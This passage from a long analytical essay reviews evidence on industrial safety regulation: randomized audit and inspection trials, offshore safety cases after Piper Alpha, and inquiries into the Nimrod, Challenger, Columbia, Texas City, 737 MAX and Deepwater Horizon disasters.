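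Private flying provides similar evidence. The Brussels Times' *EU aviation deaths soar to 116 in 2025, mostly private flights* reports that non-commercial flights, which include training and private trips, accounted for 109 deaths involving EU-registered aircraft in 2025. Commercial air transport accounted for four, although airlines carry far more people. This comparison is also imperfect because small aircraft often have one engine and one pilot, but airliners have two pilots because rules require it.

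Airlines that pass IATA's safety audit had 0.98 accidents per million flights in 2025, compared with 2.55 for other airlines. This difference is limited evidence that the audit prevents accidents, because the other airlines fly mainly turboprops, which had four times the accident rate of jets. Audited airlines may also have been better run before they were audited.

Under-reporting is a serious problem for small events but much less so for fatal ones. A chemical company can overlook a leak, and a plant that closes before its next report is due may never report its last accidents, but an airline cannot hide a crashed jet. A falling count of minor incidents may even be a bad sign if people have stopped reporting them.

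A good measure can also miss deaths that don't fit its definition. Barnett and Reig Torra estimate that Covid-19 caught on aircraft led to about 4,760 deaths worldwide between March 2020 and December 2022, mostly among people infected later by passengers. That is nearly five times the number who died on board in the accidents IATA counted from 2021 to 2025. A statistic about passengers also leaves out the more than 2,700 people killed in the September 11 attacks of 2001 who were not on the planes.

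The hardest problem is that the worst accidents are too rare to show up in a trend. An airliner carries at most a few hundred people, and crashes happen often enough to show roughly how bad they get. Chemical accidents have no comparable limit on deaths. American sites in the Risk Management Program had about six deaths a year from 2004 to 2013. An accident that killed 3,000 people, as the Bhopal leak did at the lowest estimates, would double that average even if it happened only once in 500 years. The programme has run since 1999 without such an accident, but by the 3/n rule, 27 years without one rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only a frequency higher than about once in nine years.

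## Trials and before-and-after studies of inspection, audit and safety cases

To find out why accidents fell, researchers have to compare workplaces that had an inspection, an audit or a new rule with similar workplaces that did not, and it is easy to choose a misleading comparison. Inspectors often visit a workplace because it has just had a serious accident, and injuries usually drop after an unusually bad year even without an inspection. Levine (2012), in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, gave the US Congress another example. The government's Voluntary Protection Programs recognize employers with good safety management, and members have far fewer injuries than the average for their industries. But an employer can join only if its injury rate is already below average. Even if the recommended methods were useless, some employers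 that adopted them would have a couple of lucky years and qualify, so members would still look safer than everyone else.

Random selection avoids this problem because the two groups then differ only by chance. Regulators have rarely tried it. Forty years after OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, began work, Levine still found little rigorous evidence of what the agency had achieved.

### Who pays the auditor

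The best trial is from Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 its more polluting factories have had to hire private auditors, who visit three times a year, measure the pollution and report to the state regulator. An audit firm may work for the same plant for only three years in a row, an auditor caught cheating can lose its certificate, and a plant that files no audit can lose its water and electricity. But the plant chooses and pays the auditor. Auditors and plant managers said that a report could cost as little as $200 to $300, less than it cost to take the measurements.

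Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They put a random half of the 473 eligible plants in two regions under new rules for two years. The researchers assigned each of these plants an auditor at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a flat fee high enough to cover proper measurement. Independent engineers made unannounced visits to remeasure a random fifth of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

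Near the end of the trial, the engineers also remeasured pollution at some of the plants still audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of these plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but the engineers found that 59 percent did. Most of the auditors' readings were just under the limit, low enough to pass but not so low as to raise suspicion.

| | Old rules | New rules |
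|---|---|---|
| Auditors' particle readings at 75–100 percent of the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Engineers' particle readings in the same range | 19% | 14% |
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |

Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new ones. The improvement therefore came from the new rules, not from better auditors.

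When the researchers surveyed every plant in the trial about six months after the last audit visit, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the group under the new rules. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator reserving its harshest penalties for the worst offenders. In the year before the trial, the regulator had cut off water or electricity at least once to about a tenth of the plants. Honest audits would probably have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

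The researchers made all four changes together, so the trial cannot show which mattered most. Some false reporting also continued, as the gap between 39 and 14 percent shows. The larger difficulty is applying the result elsewhere. The conflict of interest is common because many industries let the audited firm choose and pay its auditor, as AI developers usually do with outside evaluators. But while an engineer can check an auditor's smoke reading by measuring the same chimney two weeks later, nobody can check an auditor's opinion that a reactor will melt only once in 100,000 years. Random rechecks would therefore have to concentrate on things an engineer can measure, such as whether a valve closes.

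### Inspections and publicity

From 1996 to 2006, California's workplace safety agency randomly chose some of the firms it inspected in dangerous industries. Levine, with Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson, compared 409 of these firms with 409 others in the same industries and regions. All had a single site and at least ten employees.

The researchers counted insurance claims for injuries instead of using employers' own logs, because inspectors often make employers keep fuller logs, which can make an inspection appear to cause injuries. After OSHA imposed multi-million-dollar fines on a few large factories for poor record-keeping in the late 1980s, the injury rate reported by very large factories more than doubled.

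The inspected firms had 9.4 percent fewer injuries than the comparison firms, and their injury costs were 26 percent lower. The benefit lasted at least five years. The larger fall in cost suggests that inspections prevented expensive injuries more than cheap ones, although a few very large claims can greatly change the total.

The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed the firms. By 2006, 4.4 percent of the inspected firms had disappeared, compared with 5.6 percent of the others. Their estimate of the effect on sales is too imprecise to rule out harm, since it ranges from an 8.4 percent fall to an 8.8 percent rise.

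Levine called randomized trials the "gold standard" and analysed the inspections as if they were one. CLEAR, the US Labor Department's research reviewer, was more cautious. Its review, which has the same title as the study, *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, rates the evidence as moderate. The agency had drawn firms at random, but the researchers didn't have the list it drew from, so they found comparison firms by matching. Inspectors could also skip selected firms, and some of those may have ended up in the comparison group. CLEAR accepts that injuries in the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand, which makes it likely that inspections caused at least part of the difference. Most recent studies also find that inspections reduce injuries, while several from 1979 to 1991 found no effect, but none of them had random selection.

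The estimated savings are less certain than the estimated drop in injuries. An inspection cut the direct cost of injuries by about $33,000 over five years. Levine raises this to between $98,000 and $197,000 by adding lost production and other indirect costs, based on an insurer's survey of business executives. He then assumes that all American inspections work as well as those studied and gets a very rough saving of up to $22 billion a year, although about half of all inspections follow accidents or complaints and many are at much larger firms.

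The comparison may also understate what inspectors achieve, because it leaves out deterrence. If every firm in California takes more care because an inspector might come, the comparison firms will be safer too.

Johnson later measured deterrence in *Regulation by Shaming* (2020). In 2009 OSHA began to issue press releases about employers whose fines exceeded a cut-off, usually $40,000. An employer fined $41,000 is probably much like one fined $39,000, but only the first gets a press release, so comparing employers on either side of the cut-off is almost as good as assigning press releases at random. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson calculated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did. The comparison measures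 only the effect of publicizing fines close to the cut-off, and publicity would surely have less effect if every violation made the news. But press releases cost very little, provided that inspectors keep finding violations to publicize.

### Plans on paper and new owners

Many rules for dangerous industries require a company to study its own hazards and write a plan. Lori Bennear tested rules of this kind in *Are Management-Based Regulations Effective?* (2007). During the 1990s, 14 American states had laws that required factories to examine how they used toxic chemicals and plan how to use or release less, but generally did not require them to carry out the plans. Bennear compared changes in toxic releases at about 31,000 factories in states with and without these laws. Factories under the planning laws cut their releases by roughly 30 percent more than the others, but the difference was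 no longer detectable after about six years.

This is the best statistical support for Wilkinson's view that most of the benefit of a safety case comes from writing it. A manager who has to list every use of a solvent may notice that some are pointless. The fading fits that explanation, since a factory can make an easy discovery only once, and it also fits Rasmussen's account of safety campaigns. But the states chose to pass these laws, perhaps because their voters or factories were already changing. The factories also reported their own releases, and did so by weight, so one that switched to a smaller amount of something more poisonous would seem to have improved.

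Catherine Hausman used a similar design in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (2014) to study how safety changes when profit becomes more important. Around 2000, utilities whose prices the states controlled sold about half of America's reactors to independent companies whose income depended on the market. Critics feared that the new owners would spend less on safety. Hausman compared the reactors before and after the sales with reactors that were not sold, looking at fires, workers' radiation doses, the regulator's enforcement actions and events that might start an accident. Safety did not get worse by these measures and improved in some respects, while the reactors produced more electricity.

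This is probably because a reactor earns nothing while it is shut, so an owner who depends on sales has a strong motive to avoid breakdowns. Many of the buyers also ran several reactors and had more experience than the sellers. The finding is evidence that commercial pressure does not always erode safety, but it applies to an industry with a powerful regulator and to faults that quickly cost money, which the corrosion at Davis-Besse did not.

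### Piper Alpha

The safety case is the most ambitious rule of this kind, and Britain extended it to the North Sea because of the explosion on the Piper Alpha platform on 6 July 1988. The day shift had taken one of two pumps out of service and removed its safety valve for testing. They covered the open pipe with a metal plate that was not tight enough to hold pressure. That evening the other pump stopped. The night shift knew about the maintenance on the first pump but not about the missing valve, which was covered by a separate permit, and they started the first pump. Condensate, a light and very flammable mixture of hydrocarbons, escaped past the plate and exploded.

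The explosion wrecked the control room and broke through walls that could resist fire but not a blast. The firefighting pumps were on manual control, to avoid sucking in divers, and nobody could reach them. Two neighbouring platforms kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines. About twenty minutes after the explosion, the heat burst a large gas pipeline, and others followed. Many of the 167 men who died had gathered in the accommodation block to wait for a helicopter rescue that smoke and fire made impossible.

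Britain's offshore rules at the time were detailed and prescriptive. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp write in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made* that these rules encouraged oil companies to comply with a list instead of looking for the hazards of each platform. In 1980 a government committee considered giving responsibility for offshore safety to HSE, but recommended leaving it with the Department of Energy. Lord Cullen, the judge who led the public inquiry into Piper Alpha, recommended moving it to HSE and requiring safety cases, in a report with 106 recommendations. The safety case regulations took effect in May 1993. From the end of November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster, no company could legally run an installation unless HSE had accepted its safety case.

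### What the official evaluation could show

HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995), published before the transition was over, draws on an Aberdeen University survey of 21 companies, 16 that ran oil and gas platforms and five that owned drilling rigs. Managers generally liked the regulations, though many complained about the paperwork. Nine of the companies said the regulations had directly influenced how they managed safety, and most of the others gave more credit to Cullen's report. The researchers also collected questionnaires from 1,102 offshore workers, mostly at heliports. Of these, 72 percent felt more confident that companies were managing the risks, but nearly a quarter thought a safety case was a set of instructions from HSE.

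By the end of 1995, complying with the regulations had cost between £1.19 billion and £1.36 billion. The industry had spent £2.3 billion to £2.6 billion in total in response to Piper Alpha and the inquiry, and companies found it hard to say how much of that was due to the regulations. Both figures exclude some senior staff time.

HSE had forecast that the rule, written to prevent another Piper Alpha, would bring benefits of £2.6 billion to £4.6 billion over 15 years, against costs of about £1.6 billion to £2.4 billion. Only £1.1 billion of the benefit was expected to come from a lower risk of catastrophe, which would not have covered the costs. The rest was the expected saving from fewer ordinary accidents.

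HSE used the companies' calculations for 13 installations as evidence that the risk had fallen. According to these calculations, the work promised in the installations' safety cases would cut their combined expected deaths from 4 a year to 1.19, or by about 70 percent. Three old platforms accounted for 82 percent of the improvement.

These are weak grounds for saying that the regulations saved lives. The companies calculated the figures themselves, in documents meant to persuade HSE to let them operate, and some of the work was still only planned. The starting figure also looks too high. The 13 installations employed about 8 percent of the offshore workforce, so if they were typical, the whole industry should have expected around 50 deaths a year, equivalent to a Piper Alpha every three or four years. Far fewer people died in ordinary years in the North Sea. HSE argues that errors in such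 calculations tend to cancel out in a before-and-after comparison, which is reasonable if the analyst makes the same errors both times. It also admits that much of the reduction probably had other causes, since companies were already modernizing their oldest platforms for commercial reasons.

The physical changes are more convincing evidence than the percentages. After HSE questioned their safety cases, one company replaced six mooring lines on a floating platform, and another promised heat shielding along the route to the lifeboats. The owner of one drilling rig could not show that its risks were tolerable, so it withdrew the safety case and stopped offering the rig in Britain. By March 1995, HSE had raised 13 problems that companies had to solve before it would accept their cases, and 575 more that might have prevented acceptance. Examining these installations revealed real faults, though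 nobody can say how many deaths the repairs prevented.

### Leaks in the North Sea

Leaks of oil and gas are a better measure than calculated deaths, because they actually happen and because Piper Alpha began with one. Acheampong and colleagues analysed leaks from British offshore installations between 1995 and 2011, allowing for each installation's type, age, location and depth of water. The number of leaks fell by 3.2 percent a year, which adds up to about 40 percent over the period. (They also give a total fall of 21 percent, but that seems to come from reading a drop of 0.21 leaks as a percentage.)

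Their own results cast doubt on their conclusion that the decline reflects the efforts of companies and the regulator under the safety case regime. When they added the price of oil to the model, the decline shrank to 0.8 percent a year and was no longer statistically significant. When they estimated each year separately, leaks stayed within about 8 percent of the 1995 level until 2004, then dropped to roughly 40 percent below it by 2008. If the regulations caused that drop, they took more than ten years to do so. This is possible, since companies replace old equipment slowly, but in 2004 HSE also began inspecting ageing platforms for poor maintenance. The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level, which doesn't match the raw counts and suggests a fault in the data.

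Major releases, the most dangerous leaks, fell from an average of 19 a year in 1997/98 to fewer than 4 in 2011/12. This is the most encouraging figure in the study, although it is not adjusted for other changes in the industry.

To measure the effect of a rule, researchers would ideally have four numbers:

effect = (leaks in Britain after − leaks in Britain before) − (leaks elsewhere after − leaks elsewhere before)

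The comparison has to be with a similar place that lacks the rule. Acheampong and colleagues have only the first of the four numbers, the leak rate with the rule in place, because their data begin in 1995, when the regulations already covered every installation. If leaks had been falling by 3 percent a year throughout the 1980s as companies replaced old valves, the figures after 1995 could look exactly as they do even if the regulations had achieved nothing. If leaks had instead been rising by 5 percent a year as platforms aged, the same figures would mean that the regulations had greatly reduced leaks.

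Norway is the obvious country to compare with Britain, although it also regulates offshore safety. Its rules set goals, as Britain's do, but operators don't submit a British-style safety case for acceptance. Its regulator has published a series on the level of risk offshore since the early 2000s, partly because companies and unions could not agree whether cost-cutting had made the work more dangerous. For the series, the regulator counts leaks, well problems, ships on a collision course and other events that could lead to a disaster, and gives more weight to those that could kill more people. The series also includes test results for valves and gas detectors, and a regular survey of workers.

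Larger gas leaks in Norway fell from about 40 a year at the start of the series to 10 in 2007, after the industry set itself targets, and then rose again for a few years. Norway's fall was similar to Britain's but happened without British safety cases, which suggests that the document itself may not be essential. But both countries had active regulators and many of the same oil companies, so we can learn little from the comparison about what would happen without either.

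Norwegian researchers have used their better data to study why leaks happen. Vinnem and Røed, whom Acheampong and colleagues cite, found that leaks from 2008 to 2014 occurred mostly in connection with preventive maintenance, typically on night shifts. The Piper Alpha disaster happened in similar circumstances. Kongsvik and others found that installations with more leaks had a worse safety climate, meaning that workers had a lower opinion of how people there treated safety. But the survey came after the leaks, so the leaks may have lowered the workers' opinion.

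### Safety cases that nobody checks

Some companies write safety cases although no law requires them to. Ali (2019), in a master's thesis titled *The Effectiveness of Non-regulated HSE Cases in the Drilling Industry*, studied a drilling company in the Middle East where he had supervised rigs. An HSE case is a safety case that also covers health and the environment. Ali compared six onshore rigs in the two years before they had an HSE case and the two years after. There were four major accidents in each period. Other incidents rose from 28 to 35, an increase small enough to be due to chance. One of the major accidents in the second period was a fire that killed one person and burned five others.

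His survey of supervisors suggests why so little changed. A safety case could run to more than 600 pages, and 63 percent of respondents had not read all of theirs. Slightly more than half would not encourage the managers of a new rig without a safety case to get one. Yet 83 percent said the industry still needed safety cases, and many found one part useful, a chart showing which jobs must not be done at the same time.

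There were too few accidents to prove that the safety cases failed. Even if they had halved the accident rate, to an expected two major accidents in the later period, there would be a 14 percent chance of seeing four or more. A drop from four accidents to none would not have proved that they worked either, because all four would fall in the earlier period by luck alone one time in 16. The six rigs also had no comparison group.

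Ali thinks that a safety case needs a strong regulator that can challenge and reject it, and that without one a company can copy most of the text from its existing manuals. This is plausible and fits the faults HSE's assessors found in the North Sea, but his study doesn't test it because none of its rigs had a regulated safety case.

### Fewer injuries, fewer disasters?

None of these researchers measured disasters, because disasters are too rare. The 409 inspected firms in California had about 14,000 workers. At one death per 10,000 workers a year, we would expect one or two deaths annually, too few to show whether inspections prevent single deaths, let alone explosions that could kill a hundred people.

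Preventing minor injuries can also prevent deaths when both have the same cause. Repairing a loose handrail, for example, prevents both bruises and fatal falls, but it doesn't stop a pump from leaking. Many companies have nonetheless assumed that small accidents predict large ones. In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, an American insurance man, claimed that for every serious injury there were 29 minor ones and 300 accidents without injury, and managers took this to mean that preventing cuts and bruises would prevent deaths. The refinery at Texas City had used its low injury rate as a sign of safety before an explosion killed 15 people there in 2005.

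Leaks are closer to the disaster, but it matters which leaks a company prevents. British operators recorded 192 major, 2,003 significant and 2,099 minor leaks between 1992 and 2012. Suppose, for illustration, that a major leak has a 1 in 1,000 chance of becoming a disaster, a significant one 1 in 10,000 and a minor one 1 in 100,000. Halving the minor leaks would cut total leaks by 24 percent but expected disasters by only 2.5 percent. Halving the major leaks would cut total leaks by only 2 percent but expected disasters by 23 percent. A manager with a target for total leaks would be tempted to start with the minor ones, which are probably easier to prevent.

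Norway's weighted series deals with this problem better than a simple count, but can't remove it. In November 2004, while leaks were falling, gas blew out of the seabed beneath the Snorre A platform. A well can fail for reasons that have little to do with leaking pipework. The crew regained control and nobody died, but the regulator considered the blowout one of the most serious incidents ever on the Norwegian shelf.

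The benefits may extend to larger accidents. In Gujarat the dirtiest plants improved most, and in California the cost of injuries fell more than their number. If disasters tend to happen at the worst-run sites, a regime that improves those sites may prevent more disasters than the average effect suggests. This argument is weaker for a plant with good records and a hidden fault, because an inspector has no particular reason to visit that plant.

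British waters have had no accident on the scale of Piper Alpha in the 33 years since the safety case regulations took effect. Before then, the industry had one in roughly 20 years. If such accidents still happened once every 20 years on average, the chance of going 33 years without one would be about 19 percent.

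## Accident inquiries and how management schemes fail

Disasters are too rare for trials, so most of what people believe about their causes comes from inquiries. After a bad accident, a government or company appoints a panel, which can question witnesses, read internal emails and follow a decision back through decades of paperwork. Statisticians almost never get that much detail. But the panel studies an organization it already knows has failed, which limits what its findings can prove.

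### Documents in place of analysis

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel most likely overflowed during the refuelling, collected in a bay low in the fuselage and touched a pipe that ran at about 400 degrees. The bay had no fire suppression system, and the crew could not reach it. The hazard was long-standing, as the manufacturers had fitted the hot pipe in about 1969 and permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989.

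From September 2002, Ministry of Defence regulations required a safety case for every military aircraft, to identify hazards of this kind. BAE Systems, the successor to the original manufacturer, carried out the first two phases of the Nimrod's safety case. A ministry team managed the project and carried out the last phase, and the defence company QinetiQ was the independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, explains how all three failed to address the fire hazard.

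The safety case took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. BAE Systems left 40 percent of the hazards "open" and 30 percent "unclassified", including the one involving the hot pipe. At handover meetings in 2004, its staff gave the impression that they had finished and deliberately did not disclose how much was missing. The ministry's team had put a fairly junior person in charge and did not read the reports carefully, and it later classed the hot pipe as a tolerable risk. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of the reports.

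Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. Anyone who believed that had no reason to expect the safety analysis to change anything, so the analysis became a paperwork exercise. He concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the crash.

Haddon-Cave (2017), by then a High Court judge, told nuclear engineers in his speech *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* that the Nimrod's own crews and engineers had no part in writing its safety case, and that very few of them knew it existed. He also listed a dozen faults in military safety cases generally. Consultants who might never have seen the aircraft wrote the cases, gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones, and set out to argue that the aircraft was safe instead of asking how it might be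 unsafe. Auditors then checked the process and ignored the content.

Lord Cullen had heard much the same about railway safety cases in his inquiry into the 1999 train crash at Ladbroke Grove in London. A former railway inspector told him that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" instead of checking what was happening on the ground. So the problem extended beyond one aircraft and one ministry. Discouragingly, Cullen's inquiry had described it before BAE Systems finished its work, and this made no difference.

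Haddon-Cave still calls safety cases invaluable. He recommended making them short, having the armed forces write them with the people who fly and maintain the aircraft, and renaming them "risk cases". He also wanted an independent regulator, and the Military Aviation Authority began work in that role in April 2010. The Ministry of Defence (2016) reported that it had accepted 62 of his 84 recommendations in full and 18 in principle, and had rejected four, including the name "risk cases".

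It is hard to tell whether this made flying safer. An external audit panel checked only whether the authority was carrying out the recommendations, in 2012 and 2014. The ministry cannot easily compare accidents before and after the change, because its electronic records from before April 2009 do not separate accidents from lesser incidents. The Ministry of Defence's *Remembering Nimrod XV230*, an article for the twentieth anniversary of the crash, credits the review with far-reaching improvements but gives no accident figures. In it, a senior engineer also mentions "significant resource challenges". Haddon-Cave had blamed budget cuts after 1998 for distracting the ministry from safety.

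### Warnings that become routine

The people responsible for the Nimrod aircraft hardly looked at the hazard that destroyed it. NASA's engineers had spent years studying the fault that destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and each time they reviewed it, they decided the shuttle was safe to fly.

The fault was in the rubber O-rings that sealed the joints of the shuttle's boosters. The design did not allow for any damage to them. When hot gas first eroded one, engineers analysed the damage and decided that the joint could tolerate it. With that decision as a precedent, they treated similar damage as normal, and when worse damage did no harm, they extended the range they considered normal. Diane Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) compares NASA's idea of acceptable damage to "an elastic waistband".

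Vaughan's *System Effects* explains why the engineers, who were not being reckless, did not recognize the warnings. Some were mixed, because a flight with damage was followed by flights with little or none. Some were weak, because the circumstances seemed unlikely to recur. In January 1985, for example, gas reached the backup O-ring after a shuttle had stood on the launch pad through three exceptionally cold nights. Engineers thought Florida would rarely be so cold again. Other warnings were so frequent that they seemed to show the machine was working as predicted.

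NASA's Flight Readiness Review, a series of meetings before each launch, should have caught this. But the reviewers depended on the project's own engineers for information, and each level summarized the analysis for the level above, so doubts disappeared on the way up. Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. Everyone at the agency knew about the erosion, and nobody was hiding it, but they considered it an acceptable risk.

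On the evening before Challenger's launch in January 1986, 34 people at three sites discussed the cold by telephone for two and a half hours. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching below 53°F (12°C). NASA's booster manager asked whether they wanted him to wait until April. The engineers had no good data on how the O-ring seals performed in such cold, because nobody had treated the tests as urgent. Managers expected them to show that the launch was unsafe, instead of requiring the usual evidence that it was safe. Thiokol's managers then voted privately, without the engineers, to approve the launch, and all seven astronauts died the next day.

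After the Challenger accident, NASA moved or retired the managers responsible, rewrote its rules, gave astronauts a role in launch decisions and created a safety office at headquarters. But the office did not receive the direct authority over NASA's other safety staff that the Challenger inquiry had recommended, and those staff still got their funding from the activities they were checking. Budget cuts later reduced their numbers, and the Columbia investigators found one person who held three safety posts.

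In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the shuttle's wing 81.9 seconds after launch. Foam had come off the same part of the tank on about 10 percent of the flights for which NASA had pictures. After a large piece hit a booster in October 2002, managers gave the event a lower priority than earlier foam losses and postponed the deadline for dealing with it until after Columbia's flight. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers asked for military photographs of the damage. Managers cancelled the first request because it had not gone through the proper channels, and told the engineers to demonstrate a "mandatory need", which they could not do without the photographs. Columbia broke up during re-entry, and all seven astronauts aboard died.

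The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organizational causes of Challenger. This conclusion fits the theory Vaughan had published seven years before Columbia, but it is not an independent test of that theory. Vaughan worked on the board's staff, and according to NASA's *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), she wrote most of the chapter that compares the two accidents.

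A better test is to compare faults within NASA. The agency stopped launches, sometimes for months, over bad wiring, a cracked fuel duct and cracked metal balls in supporting rods. It was under the same kind of schedule pressure when it made these decisions, so pressure alone cannot explain why it kept flying with damaged O-rings and loose foam. Engineers could see how the faults that stopped launches would destroy the shuttle. The faults that became routine were ambiguous, and the shuttle had survived them many times.

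Past successes also reassured people more than they should have. Challenger's crew died on the space shuttle program's 25th flight. Even if the risk of losing a shuttle had been 1 in 25 per flight, there would have been a 38 percent chance of 24 flights without a loss. Knief (2016), in *Man-Made Catastrophes and Lessons for Risk-Based Decision Making*, writes that experience with simpler rockets suggested a risk of about 1 in 25.

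The Columbia investigators wanted technical decisions and safety staff to be independent of the people responsible for cost and schedule, and predicted that people inside NASA would resist the change. On the next flight, in July 2005, a large piece of foam came off but missed the shuttle. NASA still waited a year before launching again, which is a good sign that something had improved. The shuttle's 22 flights without a loss after Columbia are weaker evidence, because there would have been a 68 percent chance of that record even if the risk had stayed at the earlier rate of two losses in 113 flights.

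### The wrong measure

At BP's refinery in Texas City, managers did watch a safety statistic closely, and it was improving.

On 23 March 2005, workers overfilled a 52-metre tower while restarting a unit that makes a component of petrol. The gauge could measure only the bottom few metres. It showed the level slowly falling while the liquid rose to about 48 metres, and a separate high-level alarm failed to sound. The liquid overflowed into an old drum, sprayed out of a chimney that opened straight to the air, and caught fire. The explosion killed 15 contractors working in and around temporary offices nearby.

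Federal rules already required the refinery to analyse the hazards of such units and keep their instruments in working order. But managers judged safety mainly by the injury rate. American companies calculate it as

rate = injuries × 200,000 ÷ hours worked

which is the number of injuries a year for every 100 full-time workers. At a site where people work 4 million hours a year, one broken finger adds 0.05 to the rate. A cloud of flammable vapour that drifts away without catching fire adds nothing. Any number of such releases can therefore happen while the rate improves.

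The US Chemical Safety Board found that Texas City's injury rate in 2004 was about a third of the refinery average, although 23 workers had died there in the previous 30 years. Eight serious releases had come from the same drum since 1994. The injury rate was the only safety measure that affected the staff's bonuses. *Disasters are Rarely Failures of Knowledge* (2025), a note by the consultancy Primatech, adds that staff had become confident they could work around faulty alarms and equipment. A second panel, led by the former secretary of state James Baker, concluded that BP had mistaken falling injury rates for evidence that its refineries were controlling the risk of explosions.

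The proposed remedy was to measure process safety directly, by counting leaks, overdue inspections and alarms that fail when tested. The American Petroleum Institute published a standard for this in 2010. Such measurement ought to help, because a count of leaks would have shown the trouble with the drum. But BP was slow to carry out even the basic repairs. In 2009 OSHA proposed a record $87 million in penalties, largely because the company had not corrected hazards it had agreed to correct after the explosion. The Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded on the evening of 20 April 2010, the same day that BP and Transocean executives visited it, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that cost anyone a day's work.

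### A regulator that depends on the company

The FAA has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it lets some of the manufacturer's employees approve work on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any official could. In 2019 the agency's acting head told senators that doing the work itself would take about 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. Since 2009, Boeing had chosen and managed the employees who did this work at the company.

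The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier versions of the aircraft, and they tended to push its nose up in some extreme manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS to push the nose back down. It responded to a single sensor, although the aircraft had two. During development, Boeing made the software about four times as powerful, and some of the officials responsible for approving the aircraft did not know. The company assumed that if MCAS activated by mistake, pilots would respond correctly in about four seconds. One of its test pilots had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic. Boeing also left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

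In October 2018 a faulty sensor activated the MCAS flight-control software on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia, and the aircraft crashed, killing 189 people. FAA analysts then calculated that without a fix there might be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. Regulators rarely have such a calculation in time to use it. The agency told pilots how to respond to the fault and let the MAX keep flying while Boeing rewrote the software. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed for much the same reason, killing 157.

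Investigators for the House transportation committee later obtained a 2016 Boeing survey. Among respondents who worked on the FAA's behalf, 39 percent said they had experienced undue pressure. These employees had the same conflict of interest as the pollution auditors in Gujarat. Gujarat's regulator could randomly assign an auditor from another firm, but that would be hard to do at Boeing because hardly anyone outside the company understands its flight-control systems well enough to approve them.

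In December 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve each manufacturer's employee who acts on its behalf, prohibited companies from interfering with those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a Boeing jet flown by Alaska Airlines. Workers at the factory had removed the panel so that others could repair some rivets. Boeing's procedures required a record of the removal, which would have prompted an inspection after the panel was put back. Nobody made the record, so the panel wasn't inspected and its four missing bolts went unnoticed. The NTSB blamed Boeing's training and supervision, and criticized the FAA for failing to deal with repeated problems in how the factory recorded such work.

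The door panel fault suggests that the FAA was still relying on Boeing's paperwork. It doesn't show that the 2020 law failed, because the fault was in manufacturing and Congress was mainly trying to improve the approval of designs. The FAA responded by putting more inspectors in the factories and limiting MAX production to 38 a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, a few weeks after letting Boeing resume certifying some finished aircraft itself, in alternate weeks.

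The production limit is the most interesting of these measures because it makes hurrying less profitable. Other remedies mostly consist of telling people to resist the pressure to hurry. Crashes are too rare to show whether the limit works, so the FAA could instead publish the number of defects its inspectors find per aircraft on unannounced visits.

### Separate savings on one well

More than one company weakened the barriers on the Deepwater Horizon. BP was in charge of the well, Transocean owned the rig, and Halliburton supplied the cement that was supposed to keep the oil and gas in the rock. Primatech puts the cost of running the rig at around $1 million a day, and the well was behind schedule and over budget.

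| Barrier | How it was weaker than planned | Company |
|---|---|---|
| Cement at the bottom of the well | Laboratory tests had suggested that the mixture might be unstable | Halliburton |
| Specialist test of the cement | The crew hired to run the test flew home without doing it | BP |
| Crew watching for gas | Other work at the same time made changes in flow hard to see | BP and Transocean |
| Blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed | Overdue for a full overhaul, with faults in both control units | Transocean |

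The crew did carry out a simpler pressure test, which showed that the well was leaking, but they convinced themselves that the result had a harmless explanation. Gas reached the rig that evening and exploded, killing 11 people. The blowout preventer failed to seal the well.

Suppose a well has four independent barriers and each fails once in 100 demands. All four then fail together once in 100 million demands. If one company makes its barrier ten times worse to save a day's work, they fail together once in 10 million, which still looks negligible to that company. But if all four barriers become ten times worse, they fail together once in 10,000, so the risk has risen ten-thousandfold even though nobody made more than a tenfold change. Jens Rasmussen described the same pattern in the Zeebrugge ferry disaster.

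President Obama's commission on the Deepwater Horizon spill observed that many of the decisions that increased the risk also saved time and money, whether or not anyone intended the trade-off. It found no adequate system for considering the risks and savings together. Some of the failures were simply mistakes, such as misreading the pressure test.

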